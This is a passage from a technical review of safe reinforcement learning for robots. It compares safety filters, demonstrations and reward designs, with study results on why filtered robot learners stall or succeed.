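| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier function, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Barrier function, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier function, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Barrier function, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

Relaxing a filter beyond a certain point can add many violations for little extra return. Raising the gain from 0 to 1 recovered most of the lost return and added about ten attempts with a violation. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 11 points of return and about 200 attempts with a violation.

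Designers can also relax a filter over time. Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield for 1,000 attempts and then removed it, either at once or gradually, by applying it less and less often. Over 5,000 training attempts, agents averaged 3,153 violations if they never had a shield, 1,867 if they lost it suddenly and 27 if they lost it gradually. Gradual removal also kept performance close to that of agents with a permanent shield. But it gives up the guarantee of zero violations, so it is suitable only where an occasional failure is acceptable.

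### Learned filters

A learned filter is meant to reduce mistaken blocking without accepting more risk. FAITH, published in October 2026, trains a network to predict the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then behaves as safely as it can. A second network uses these predictions to change risky actions as little as possible. The task policy trains with the filter in place and receives only the task reward. In the walking test, FAITH matched the safety of the strictest barrier filter and kept 97% of the unfiltered return.

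The better filter may explain only part of this advantage. The barrier filters corrected a policy that had trained without them, while FAITH's policy had learned to work with its filter. When Zhang and colleagues removed that part of the training in a circle-driving task, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe attempts fell from 100% to 98.4%. This supports the advice to train and deploy with the same filter, which *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also follows in its touchdown game.

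FAITH lacks the formal guarantee because its safety predictions can be wrong. Its training also involves violations, since the safety network learns partly from unsafe experience. Weakening the safety term in the filter's training brought little benefit. At a quarter of the usual maximum weight, the share of safe attempts in the circle-driving task fell to 95.3%, with no gain. In a simpler task, where the reward was highest outside the safe area, almost no attempts remained safe.

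Performance also suffered more when danger was harder to avoid. In a second humanoid test, a push at the start of each attempt could send the robot towards a protected area. With FAITH, the robot stayed safe in 85% of attempts, compared with 22% without a filter, but its average return was 80 instead of 123. The robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the area, which is sensible if the area stands for a person. Even a permissive filter can therefore greatly reduce task performance when safety and the task conflict.

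*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter to draw the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, and gives it a higher reward for restricting the policy less. The filter learns from simulated experience in an approximate model of the environment, so errors in the model can put the boundary in the wrong place.

### An adjustable intervention weight

Some filters let the operator choose how strongly to intervene after training. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, built one for a robot hand with 16 joints that moves objects into requested positions without dropping them. The filter adds a correction $\delta$ to the policy's action. During training it receives the following reward at each step until the hand drops the object:

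$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16}.$$

A large weight $w$ penalizes corrections heavily, so the filter stays close to the policy. At $w = 0$, the filter can intervene freely. It trains with many values of $w$ and takes the weight as an input, so the operator can change $w$ without retraining.

Chuang and colleagues tested the hand with $w = 0.5$ on four objects. When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. The average number of goals reached before the first drop rose from 31.8 to 42.9 out of 50. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46 and the share of goals reached from 71.8% to 66.7%. In simulation, larger weights generally let the hand reach more goals but led to earlier drops.

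The filter is not given the goal or rewarded for reaching it, so it can protect the object by stopping the task. In one test, the hand had to keep an object turning while the robot's arm moved. The filter raised the number of trials in which the object stayed in the hand from 32 to 38 out of 40, but it stopped the rotation in 3 of 10 trials with a lightbulb held high above the palm. In another test, with the palm facing up and the arm still, it cut the average number of turns per goal from 1.24 to 0.74. The hand dropped no bulbs in that test even without the filter, so the filter made the hand less active without any measured gain in safety.

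These results come from a policy that had finished training before the filter was added. They show that intervention can be tuned to suit a task, but not whether less intervention would have helped the policy learn.

### Braking along the planned path

A filter can also disrupt a task less by choosing a better replacement action. The definition of a perfect filter doesn't specify which replacement to use. In the limit, this choice doesn't affect the best achievable return, but it can greatly affect how well a policy performs if it has already finished learning.

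Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, studied policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations. If a filter pushes a robot sideways to avoid a person, the robot may end up in a position no demonstration covered, and the policy may not recover. Their filter instead slows or stops the robot along its planned path. Before each short movement, it checks that the robot could still brake safely wherever a nearby person or object might move in the meantime. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speed measurements, so slowing the robot does not produce unfamiliar inputs.

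In one real-world task, a robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. The arm succeeded in 80% of attempts with path-consistent braking and 43% with a barrier filter that pushed it away. Across all the real-world tests, the average success rate was 80% with braking and 79% with no filter. Römer and colleagues observed no safety violations with braking, but every attempt without a filter included one, so the safe success rate without a filter was zero.

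The guarantee depends on known limits on how fast people and objects can move and how large measurement errors can be. Römer and colleagues also relaxed the definition of safety for two tasks, taking a block from a person's hand and feeding a person. In these tasks, the robot could make contact as long as its kinetic energy stayed below an injury threshold. A ban on all contact would have made both impossible.

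Retreating is sometimes a better replacement than braking. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found that retreating from the hazard preserved much more task success than holding still. Staying as close as possible to the policy's command left considerably more danger and did not measurably improve success. The best safety margin could also depend on the object the robot was carrying.

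The difference probably lies in whether the hazard goes away. In the sorting task, the person's hand moves on and the robot can continue, but a battery terminal and the obstacle between the sponge and the basket stay where they are. An arm that could only brake along its planned path would still stop in front of that obstacle and wait.

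## The case that the learner lacks examples of success

A learner that has never completed its task has no success to learn from, however carefully its designers tune the filter and the reward. Some researchers therefore argue that neither matters much until the policy sometimes succeeds. They propose giving the learner demonstrations, which a person usually records by doing the task with the robot by remote control.

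In the corridor of ten cells, the cautious filter cut an untrained learner's chance of success to 1 in 128,000. Suppose that demonstrations teach the learner to keep close to the centre line, so that in every cell it makes a forward movement that the filter accepts with probability 0.9. Under the same filter, it then succeeds with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

The penalty of 0.01 per override now hardly matters. The filter rejects at most one movement per attempt on average, so acting has an expected return of about 0.34, compared with zero for standing still. Improvement is also rewarded immediately, since raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.91 increases the success rate by about four percentage points.

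These demonstrations work because they show movements that the filter accepts. A learner might instead pick up only the habit of moving forward 90% of the time. If the filter still passed one in five of those movements in the three narrow cells, the chance of success would be

$$0.9^{7} \times 0.18^{3} \approx 0.003,$$

which is below the 1% at which acting starts to pay. Demonstrations therefore have to cover the places where the filter intervenes.

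### Imitation first, and demonstrations in the training data

The most common approach is to train the policy by imitation before reinforcement learning. The policy first learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, then improves by trial and error. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on picking up and placing objects. Without the imitation stage, the model never succeeded on the real robot and almost never in simulation, even after several million steps. Training still included an imitation term alongside the reward, so the demonstrations were useful only if the model imitated them before reinforcement learning. *WoVR* (2026) gives harder tasks more demonstrations so that the policy succeeds often enough before reinforcement learning begins.

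Demonstrations can also shape the learner's value estimates. *Fill in the Blanks* (Basiri Azad and Boedecker, 2025) calculates values from a few successful demonstrations and uses them as early training targets. The learner then rates actions like the demonstrator's highly before it has earned any reward.

Another option is to keep demonstrations in the data throughout reinforcement learning. In the policy-gradient update described earlier, ten failed attempts all get a weight of zero, so the policy does not change. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every demonstrated action a fixed weight of +1, so each update makes those actions more likely whether or not the robot has succeeded. It mixes the robot's own attempts with demonstrations recorded in similar-looking situations.

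In one experiment, a robot that had already learned from several hundred demonstrations had to fold a shirt, a long task with a sparse reward. It succeeded in 86% of trials when the reinforcement learning data included demonstrations, but in only 21% when it learned from its own attempts alone, and in that case the updates were unstable. A version that replaced reinforcement learning with more imitation reached 71%, so trial and error without demonstrations appears to have destroyed much of what the robot had learned. Each version had only 14 trials, but the gap between 86% and 21% is unlikely to be due to chance.

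Guidance need not last throughout training. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) used a pretrained model to suggest actions early on and later switched it off. PPO, a standard algorithm, often failed to learn the paper's tasks from simplified, sparse rewards. With guidance, success rates were higher on every task, and they often kept rising after the guidance ended.

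### How overrides lead to unfamiliar states

A filter can push a robot that learned by imitation into states that its demonstrations did not cover, a problem called distribution shift. Scripted controllers have a similar weakness. When Tabbara and colleagues filtered a controller that stacked blocks, most failures came after the filter had moved the gripper into a pose from which the controller could no longer grasp the block properly. The path-consistent braking of Römer and colleagues reduces distribution shift but cannot provide a detour.

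Huang and colleagues propose training on more varied demonstrations and give a short proof of when this brings the training data closer to the states the robot will meet. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in a more varied set, and $p_\phi$ the distribution the robot visits when it runs with the filter. If the varied set makes up a fraction $\beta$ of the data, the training distribution is

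$$p' = (1-\beta)\,p_0 + \beta\,p_\nu.$$

The distance between two distributions is

$$D(q,r) = \int |q(s) - r(s)|\,ds,$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. Assume that the varied demonstrations are closer to the filtered robot's states than the ordinary ones are, so that $D(p_\nu,p_\phi) < D(p_0,p_\phi)$. Then for any $\beta > 0$,

$$D(p',p_\phi) \le (1-\beta)\,D(p_0,p_\phi) + \beta\,D(p_\nu,p_\phi) < D(p_0,p_\phi).$$

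The first step uses the triangle inequality, and the second uses the assumption. For example, if the ordinary demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6 and the varied ones at 0.8, a data set with three varied demonstrations for every ordinary one is at a distance of at most 1.0.

Designers cannot check the assumption in advance, because they do not know where the filter will push the robot. The proof also treats $p_\phi$ as fixed, although new training data change the policy and therefore the states it visits. A closer match does not guarantee more success either, because the policy still has to learn the right action in the states it has seen.

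### Varied demonstrations on a real arm

Huang and colleagues tested the idea, which they call InteR-VLA, on a Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and in every trial an obstacle blocked the shortest path. The filter was a control barrier function that treated the gripper and the obstacle as ellipsoids and kept them apart. Two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, controlled the arm in separate trials.

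Each model trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task plus one of three sets of 150 more. The ordinary set repeated the direct path, with obstacles present but out of the way. In the varied set, no obstacle blocked the direct path, but the demonstrator followed curved paths or kept to the left or right. In the avoidance set, an obstacle blocked the direct path and the demonstrator went over it or round either side.

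The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the arm completed the task. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every trial, so its safe success rate was zero in all four rows. With the filter, it hit nothing, so the last three columns also give its safe success rates.

| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
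| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

When π0.5 was trained on ordinary demonstrations, the filter raised the share of collision-free trials from 0% to 100%, but the policy succeeded in one trial in 20 on each task. Training on the same number of more varied demonstrations raised safe success to between 65% and 90%. The filter reduced GR00T N1.5's success less, and not at all on the sponge task, so the loss depends on the policy as well as on the filter.

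The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 completed the sponge task safely in 50% of trials after varied training and 60% after avoidance training, compared with 5% after ordinary training. When the number of demonstrations was fixed, success rose as the demonstrator used more ways round the obstacle. Varied and avoidance training also beat ordinary training by at least 20 percentage points on obstacles of new sizes, types and positions. With two obstacles in the way of the sponge, or an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object in front of the drawer, π0.5 succeeded in at least 55% of trials after varied or avoidance training and in at most 5% after ordinary training.

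One result fits the coverage argument less well. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task. The model then closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% after ordinary training alone, although none of the drawer demonstrations took an indirect route. It may have learned something general about detours rather than what to do in particular states.

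Something other than distribution shift could also explain the failures. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) studied a simple controller steering towards a goal past one round obstacle. The filter created a stable resting point on the obstacle's edge, and the system stopped there from a range of starting positions. After training, the system reached the goal from every starting position tested. Such a resting point can stop a robot even in a familiar state. Varied demonstrations could fix this problem too, by teaching the policy to propose a sideways movement, so the success rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

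InteR-VLA used only imitation learning, and the filter was active only after training. The study therefore supports the argument about coverage but does not test whether demonstrations help a learner that would otherwise fail with a sparse reward.

### Replaying a single demonstration

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did use a sparse reward in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two real robot arms on six tasks: inserting a plug and a USB connector, hanging up three objects, and opening a drawer with a hook. The only reward came from a person who marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

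Before designing their method, Liu and colleagues examined when human supervisors had to step in during this kind of training. In one common case, the robot's movements shrank until it oscillated around a fixed position. This resembles the hovering arm, and it can occur without a safety filter. They attribute it to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

The method uses one recorded demonstration in two ways. First, it keeps the robot moving along the demonstrated path. A window slides forward along the recording, and if the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, a motion planner brings it back. The planner ignores points behind the robot, so it never undoes progress. Second, it helps the robot when it gets stuck near the object. If the gripper has moved less than 5 mm along the path in 20 steps, the robot returns to a safe point and replays the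 recorded segment that leads to stable contact. The learner trains on these corrections as well as on its own attempts. Once it completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the corrections are permanently turned off.

After 8 to 45 minutes of training, depending on the task, the robots were tested with the corrections switched off and succeeded in all 50 attempts on every task. The comparison method, SERL, trained for the same time with 20 demonstrations in its data. It succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts with the USB connector, 6 of 50 on one of the hanging tasks and none on the other four tasks. A version of SERL with a human supervisor also reached 50 out of 50, but needed more time on the three hanging tasks, for example 70 minutes instead of 35 for hanging up a spoon.

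SERL's failures weaken the simplest form of the argument, that a learner only needs some examples of success. SERL had 20 times as many examples and still never succeeded on most tasks within the time allowed. The difference came from a mechanism that kept bringing the robot back to states where success was near. This mechanism could also do harm. When Liu and colleagues removed the replay but kept the sliding window, learning on the two insertion tasks was worse than with SERL, because the window could lead the robot into positions where it got stuck. When they never switched the corrections off, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined, partly because the policy came to depend on them.

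On the plug task, the learner did more than copy the 99-step demonstration, since the first policy to succeed in all 50 attempts took 54 steps. But most of the training used a fixed starting position, and each task involved a single target object. Liu and colleagues note that one recording cannot show how to recover from many kinds of failure.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

Demonstrations or simulated training can also produce a complete policy that is safe but performs poorly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy, called a prior, both as a starting point and as a fallback. Their method, SOOPER, lets the learner take an action $a_t$ only if

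$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost of violations so far in the attempt, and $d$ is the safety budget. $Q$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and the prior then takes over. It includes a penalty where the learner's model of the environment is uncertain. If the total reaches the budget, the prior acts instead.

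The prior is a fallback that, unlike a brake, can do the task to some extent. The learner practises in its model of the environment, where an attempt ends as soon as the prior would take over. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the return that the prior would have earned from that point, so it gains by finding something better than the prior's mediocre performance. As the model becomes more accurate, the method uses the prior less often.

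Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every training attempt and performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof requires a safe prior and a model with sound uncertainty estimates. Because the guarantee covers expected cost, the actual cost of an individual attempt can still exceed the budget. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, the method roughly doubled the prior's reward over five training runs and met the constraint throughout.

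A further test separated the prior's two roles, as starting policy and as fallback. A simulated robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one the prior was trained on. Learners that started from scratch, including one that used the prior as its fallback, did not perform well within 200 attempts. A learner that started from the prior but fell back on braking met the safety constraint and improved, though more slowly than SOOPER. The starting policy therefore mattered more than the fallback. However, rewards were dense in both this test and the race car test, so neither result shows how a prior affects a learner that gets no reward until it succeeds.

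### The limits of demonstrations

The labour needed to collect demonstrations varies widely. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, cite earlier work in which people steered robots for between a few hours and more than 100 hours per task. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, spent only 30 to 60 minutes per task on a real Franka arm, but they had to record three kinds of demonstration: completing the task, recovering from near-failure, and failing.

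They used the recordings to train a task policy and a recovery policy, along with a network that predicts failures a few steps ahead. When the network predicts a failure, the recovery policy takes over. They then improved the task policy through reinforcement learning with these overrides in place. Compared with the same training without overrides, failures that would need human help fell by 73% on average across three real tasks, and performance rose by 11%. A learner that already has a competent policy can therefore benefit from overrides during training.

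Some learners still did poorly after starting from a pretrained policy. In simulation, Li and colleagues gave the same pretrained policy to three constrained algorithms, including CPO, which Wagner and colleagues had found to be passive on other tasks. On a task that required pushing a puck without losing it over the edge of the workspace, the three had final average returns between 95 and 421, while the method with learned overrides reached 4,594. Li and colleagues suggest that training on the constrained algorithms' objectives made the policy lose what it had learned. These results are evidence against the claim that safety enforcement hardly matters once the learner has examples of success.

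Demonstrations can also miss states where the robot needs them. Xiao and colleagues trained an arm to pick up a cube. After training on human demonstrations alone, it succeeded in only 10 of 30 trials. It often failed because it pushed the cube into a corner, which no human demonstrator had visited, and the gripper got stuck there. To get better data, they let the robot's own policy act for a random number of steps, then had a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, finish the task. After training on this data, the arm succeeded in all 30 trials. Both kinds of data gave perfect results on a second task, inserting a peg, so the missing states matter only where the robot strays from the demonstrator's path.

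The same approach might help with a safety filter. If recordings began in the states where the filter has pushed the robot, a demonstrator wouldn't have to guess those states. But making them requires a policy that can already recover from those states, and Xiao and colleagues' second policy learned to recover with help from a model trained on 200 human demonstrations.

The filter is still needed even when the demonstrations are well chosen. Huang and colleagues ran π0.5 on the sponge task with the filter switched off. After varied training, it avoided collisions in 80% of trials with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. After avoidance training, it did so in 65% of trials with familiar obstacles and 35% with unfamiliar ones, even though those demonstrations had shown the arm going round real obstacles. With the filter on, it had no collisions in any of these conditions.

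## The case that the reward is badly designed

Training pushes a policy towards whatever behaviour scores best under its reward. If success is very rare and nearly every attempt incurs a penalty, the best-scoring behaviour is to stand still. On this view, a motionless robot shows that training worked and that the designers wrote the wrong reward. The remedy is to reward progress and penalise only dangerous actions.

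A weak reward can limit learning even without a safety mechanism. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained a simulated racing car with the standard algorithm PPO. On a clear track with no safety constraint, its average return at the end of training was only 1.6 over 1,000 steps. Tetteh and Fleming attribute this to the sparse task reward. On a track with eight barricades, PPO reached 1.3 and three constrained algorithms reached between 0.2 and 0.7. The constraints may have lowered the return further, but it was already low without them.

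### Potential-based shaping

Rewards for progress are easy to get wrong. Suppose that after every step the corridor robot receives a reward equal to the fraction of the distance to the goal it has covered, and that an attempt lasts up to 100 steps. A robot that goes straight to the goal collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9 = 4.5 points on the way and one point on arrival, which ends the attempt with a total of 5.5. A robot that stops one cell short collects the same 4.5 points, then 0.9 for each of the remaining 91 steps, for a total of 86.4, almost 16 times as much.

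Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how promising each state is, and adds the following reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential is zero once the attempt has ended. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the added rewards come to

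$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The remainder depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy score best in some environments.

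In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be the fraction of the way covered and, for simplicity, let $\gamma = 1$. Each cell the robot advances earns 0.1 points, and waiting earns nothing. On arrival the potential drops from 0.9 to zero, so the robot loses the 0.9 points it has collected, receives its prize of one point, and still ends with a total of one point. A robot that runs out of time halfway loses the 0.5 points it has collected and ends with zero.

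The immediate rewards now favour moving, even with the cautious filter and its penalty of 0.01 points per override. In a narrow cell, a forward movement has a one in five chance of earning 0.1 points and a four in five chance of losing 0.01, an average gain of 0.012. Without shaping, the same movement loses 0.008 points on average unless it eventually leads to a success.

How much potential-based shaping helps depends on the algorithm. REINFORCE uses the whole return from each step onwards, and in a failed attempt the shaping rewards from step $t$ add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ whatever the robot does next. A baseline that has learned the usual return from that state cancels this amount exactly, so ten failed attempts still produce no update. Algorithms that judge an action by its immediate reward plus a learned estimate of what will follow can benefit early in training, before that estimate has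 adjusted to the shaping. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that such a learner makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial value estimates already include the potential. The shaping therefore acts as a first guess about which states are valuable, which experience can override.

Designers can let a failed attempt keep its credit, but they then lose the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping rewards, which lack this guarantee. Designers can also phase out the shaping during training, as *Turning Safety into Competence* does in its touchdown game.

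### Parking at high-reward points

A reward for being in a particular place can also make a robot stop when it should keep moving. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot to collect data along the edge of the region where its simulator is reliable. The policy learns entirely in simulation and does not change after deployment. If the reward is highest on the edge, the robot can go to one point there and stay, which they call parking.

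Let $U(s)$ estimate how unreliable the simulator is in state $s$, and let the edge be the set of states where $U$ equals a chosen level. For a step $\Delta = s' - s$, the proposed reward is

$$r' = \alpha(s)\,\langle \nabla U(s), \Delta\rangle + \beta(s)\,\langle W\nabla U(s), \Delta\rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla U$ points towards greater uncertainty. The factor $\alpha$ is positive inside the reliable region and negative beyond its edge, so the $\alpha$ term rewards movement towards the edge from either side. This term cannot keep the robot moving along the edge, because the rewards from a pure gradient add up to the difference in $U$ between the end and the start of the path, which is zero on the edge. Potential-based shaping is harmless because of the same cancellation.

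The $\beta$ term supplies the missing incentive. In two dimensions, the matrix $W$ turns the gradient by 90 degrees so that it points along the edge, where $\beta$ is largest. The robot then earns reward as long as it keeps moving in that direction.

Roknilamouki and colleagues tested this on a simulated point robot in two dimensions, using an uncertainty map they specified. With no task reward, the robot with the new reward circled the uncertain region. A robot rewarded only for its location jittered around one part of the edge, and its average speed along the edge was close to zero. When they restored the reward for reaching a goal, the robot with the new reward circled first and went to the goal near the end of the attempt.

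In more than two dimensions, there are many directions along an edge, and Roknilamouki and colleagues warn that the robot may settle into a single loop. The fix also suits only tasks that require continued movement. The $\beta$ term deliberately changes the best policy, and a similar reward for circling the obstacle would reward the sponge-carrying arm for delaying its delivery.

### Why a fixed penalty weight fails

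The right penalty size can change during training. Suppose an untrained arm succeeds in 1% of attempts and hits the obstacle in 30%, and the designers subtract $\beta$ points per collision. Moving has an expected return of $0.01 - 0.3\beta$, which is better than standing still only if $\beta$ is below 0.033.

Later, the arm has learned two routes. The direct one succeeds 90% of the time and causes a collision 30% of the time, and a detour succeeds 80% of the time with no collisions. The detour scores higher only if

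$$0.8 > 0.9 - 0.3\beta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \beta > 0.33.$$

No fixed weight meets both conditions. A weight of 0.1 is too large at the start, when it favours standing still, and too small later, when it favours the route with collisions.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model inside a learned video simulator and, instead of fixing the weight on the collision penalty, adjusts it to keep the predicted collision risk within a budget. On simulated arm tasks with obstacles near the target, its average safe success rate was 8.25 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. An adjustable weight can still rise at the wrong time, because an untrained policy may collide most often when it most needs to explore. SafeDojo reduces this problem by starting from a policy trained on collision-free demonstrations.

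### Separating the task from recovery

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, apply the task reward and the safety signal in different states, so that the two do not compete in every update. Their method trains a safety critic, $Q^s(o,a)$, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it takes action $a$ after seeing image $o$ and then behaves as safely as it can. This is the quantity behind reachability-based filters, but here it decides which signal trains the policy:

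$$L = \zeta\,L_{\text{reward}} + \beta\,(1-\zeta)\,L_{\text{safety}}, \qquad L_{\text{safety}} = -Q^s(o,\bar a).$$

Here $\bar a$ is the policy's average action. The switch $\zeta$ is 1 if the critic's score for that action is above a safety threshold and 0 otherwise. The policy learns only from the task reward in states where $\zeta$ is 1, and only to become safer in states where it is 0. The adjustable weight $\beta$ therefore never penalises movement in states where $\zeta$ is 1. After training, the policy runs without a filter.

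The critic needs a measure of how safe each moment is, which a camera does not provide directly. A separate vision-language model therefore rates the training images on factors such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has. Tayal and Nambi calibrate these ratings with one label per attempt that records whether anything unsafe happened.

The main comparison is with SafeVLA, which applies an adjustable penalty in every state. In the table, an attempt counts as a success only if it involves no violation, so the percentages are safe success rates. Cost is the average total safety cost per attempt.

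| Simulated task | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car round obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Indoor navigation, TurtleBot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reaching past an obstacle, Franka arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

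The success rate rose by 13 percentage points on average. Tayal and Nambi report that cost fell by 57% on average, although the mean of the five reductions in the table is 47%.

A further test on the TurtleBot task isolates the effect of the switch. With the same critic and image ratings, a penalty applied in every state gave a success rate of 33% and a cost of 7.80. The switch raised success to 54% and lowered the cost to 6.90. Safety improved only slightly, so most of the benefit came from letting the policy pursue the task freely where it was safe. This is good evidence that the objective alone can reduce performance, though from a single task.

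The switch also depends on a graded safety signal. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the image ratings with a simple record of whether the robot had collided, success fell from 54% to 31% on the TurtleBot task and from 45% to 25% on the arm task. Cost also fell, from 6.90 to 2.80 on the TurtleBot task and from 3.50 to 1.20 on the arm task. They explain that the critic then classified too many states as dangerous and kept the policy out of useful ones. On household fetching, however, success rose from 49% to 60% with the simple record.

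All five tasks were simulated, and the policies began from pretrained models. Fine-tuning with no safety mechanism already gave safe success rates of 8% to 45%. The results therefore don't show whether separating the two signals would help a robot that has never succeeded.

### Charging the learner for overrides

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) argues that penalizing each correction gives the learner a warning before any violation happens, and that the size of a correction shows how unsafe the proposed action was. But as in the corridor, a learner can avoid the penalty either by acting safely or by giving up the task.

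Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where the penalty kept learning from stalling. They trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart, with the filter as part of the environment. Without a penalty, four of ten training runs never learned, and their final returns were between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 in the others. In one stalled run, the filter turned 55% of the possible actions into the same executed action, and the critic gave almost identical values to all actions. Action aliasing can therefore stop learning completely when the filter is part of the environment, although Markgraf and colleagues had seen no such failures with that setup.

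With a penalty weight of 0.3, all four stalled runs recovered to returns between 134 and 137, with no violations. The runs that had already learned were unaffected. A weight of 1 was less reliable, and one run recovered only partly.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin reported the opposite result in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (November 2026). Three simulated robots learned to cross an arena with four obstacles. All the learners trained with a safety filter, but the main tests were run without it. Robots trained with no penalty for filter overrides reached all their goals, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision. A second group used the same algorithm and filter, but its reward also penalised overrides and moving too fast towards a safety boundary. Collisions fell to 44% of episodes, but the robots reached only 11.4% of their goals.

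The robots trained with the penalties still reached almost no goals when the filter was switched back on. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that every route through a crowded crossing comes close to something, so the robots learned to avoid the crossing. With two obstacles instead of four, the penalised robots reached 99.3% of their goals. They failed with four obstacles even though the reward included a shaping term for progress towards the goal. The two penalties were always used together, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the harm came from penalising overrides.

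Markgraf and colleagues tested the override penalty by itself. The table shows average results for TD3, a standard algorithm, with no penalty and with a penalty weight of 2, the largest they tried.

| Task | Overrides, no charge | Overrides, charge | Return, no charge | Return, charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a quadrotor | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
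| Managing a building's energy use | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |
| Navigating past obstacles | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |

The penalty improved the quadrotor's return, though results varied widely. In the energy task, it eliminated overrides but lowered the return, so a low override count is not enough to show that a penalty has worked. In the navigation task, it increased overrides and lowered the return, whereas a weight of 0.5 made little difference.

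One way to limit the harm is to cap the total penalty. *Res-HIL* (2026) trains a robot hand with a human supervisor who sometimes takes over. It penalises the few actions before each takeover, with the largest penalty for the last one, but only for a fixed number of takeovers per attempt. The cap is meant to stop penalties from outweighing the sparse task reward. Failed attempts also incur a final penalty, so if running out of time counts as failure, the robot cannot avoid every penalty by standing still.

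With frequent penalties, a policy can also score higher by ending an attempt early. If the penalty is 0.01 points for each step and 0.5 for a crash, a policy that crashes immediately loses fewer points than one that survives for 100 steps without succeeding. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards to prevent this when training a filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues' own method does not use the penalty. The policy learns from the actions the robots actually executed, after any correction, and copies the filter's output in artificial near-collision states. In the four-obstacle test without a filter, the robots had no collisions and reached 93.4% of their goals. Designers can therefore teach a policy to act safely without penalizing every approach to danger, if they have a good filter for it to copy.

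### Deciding what counts as progress

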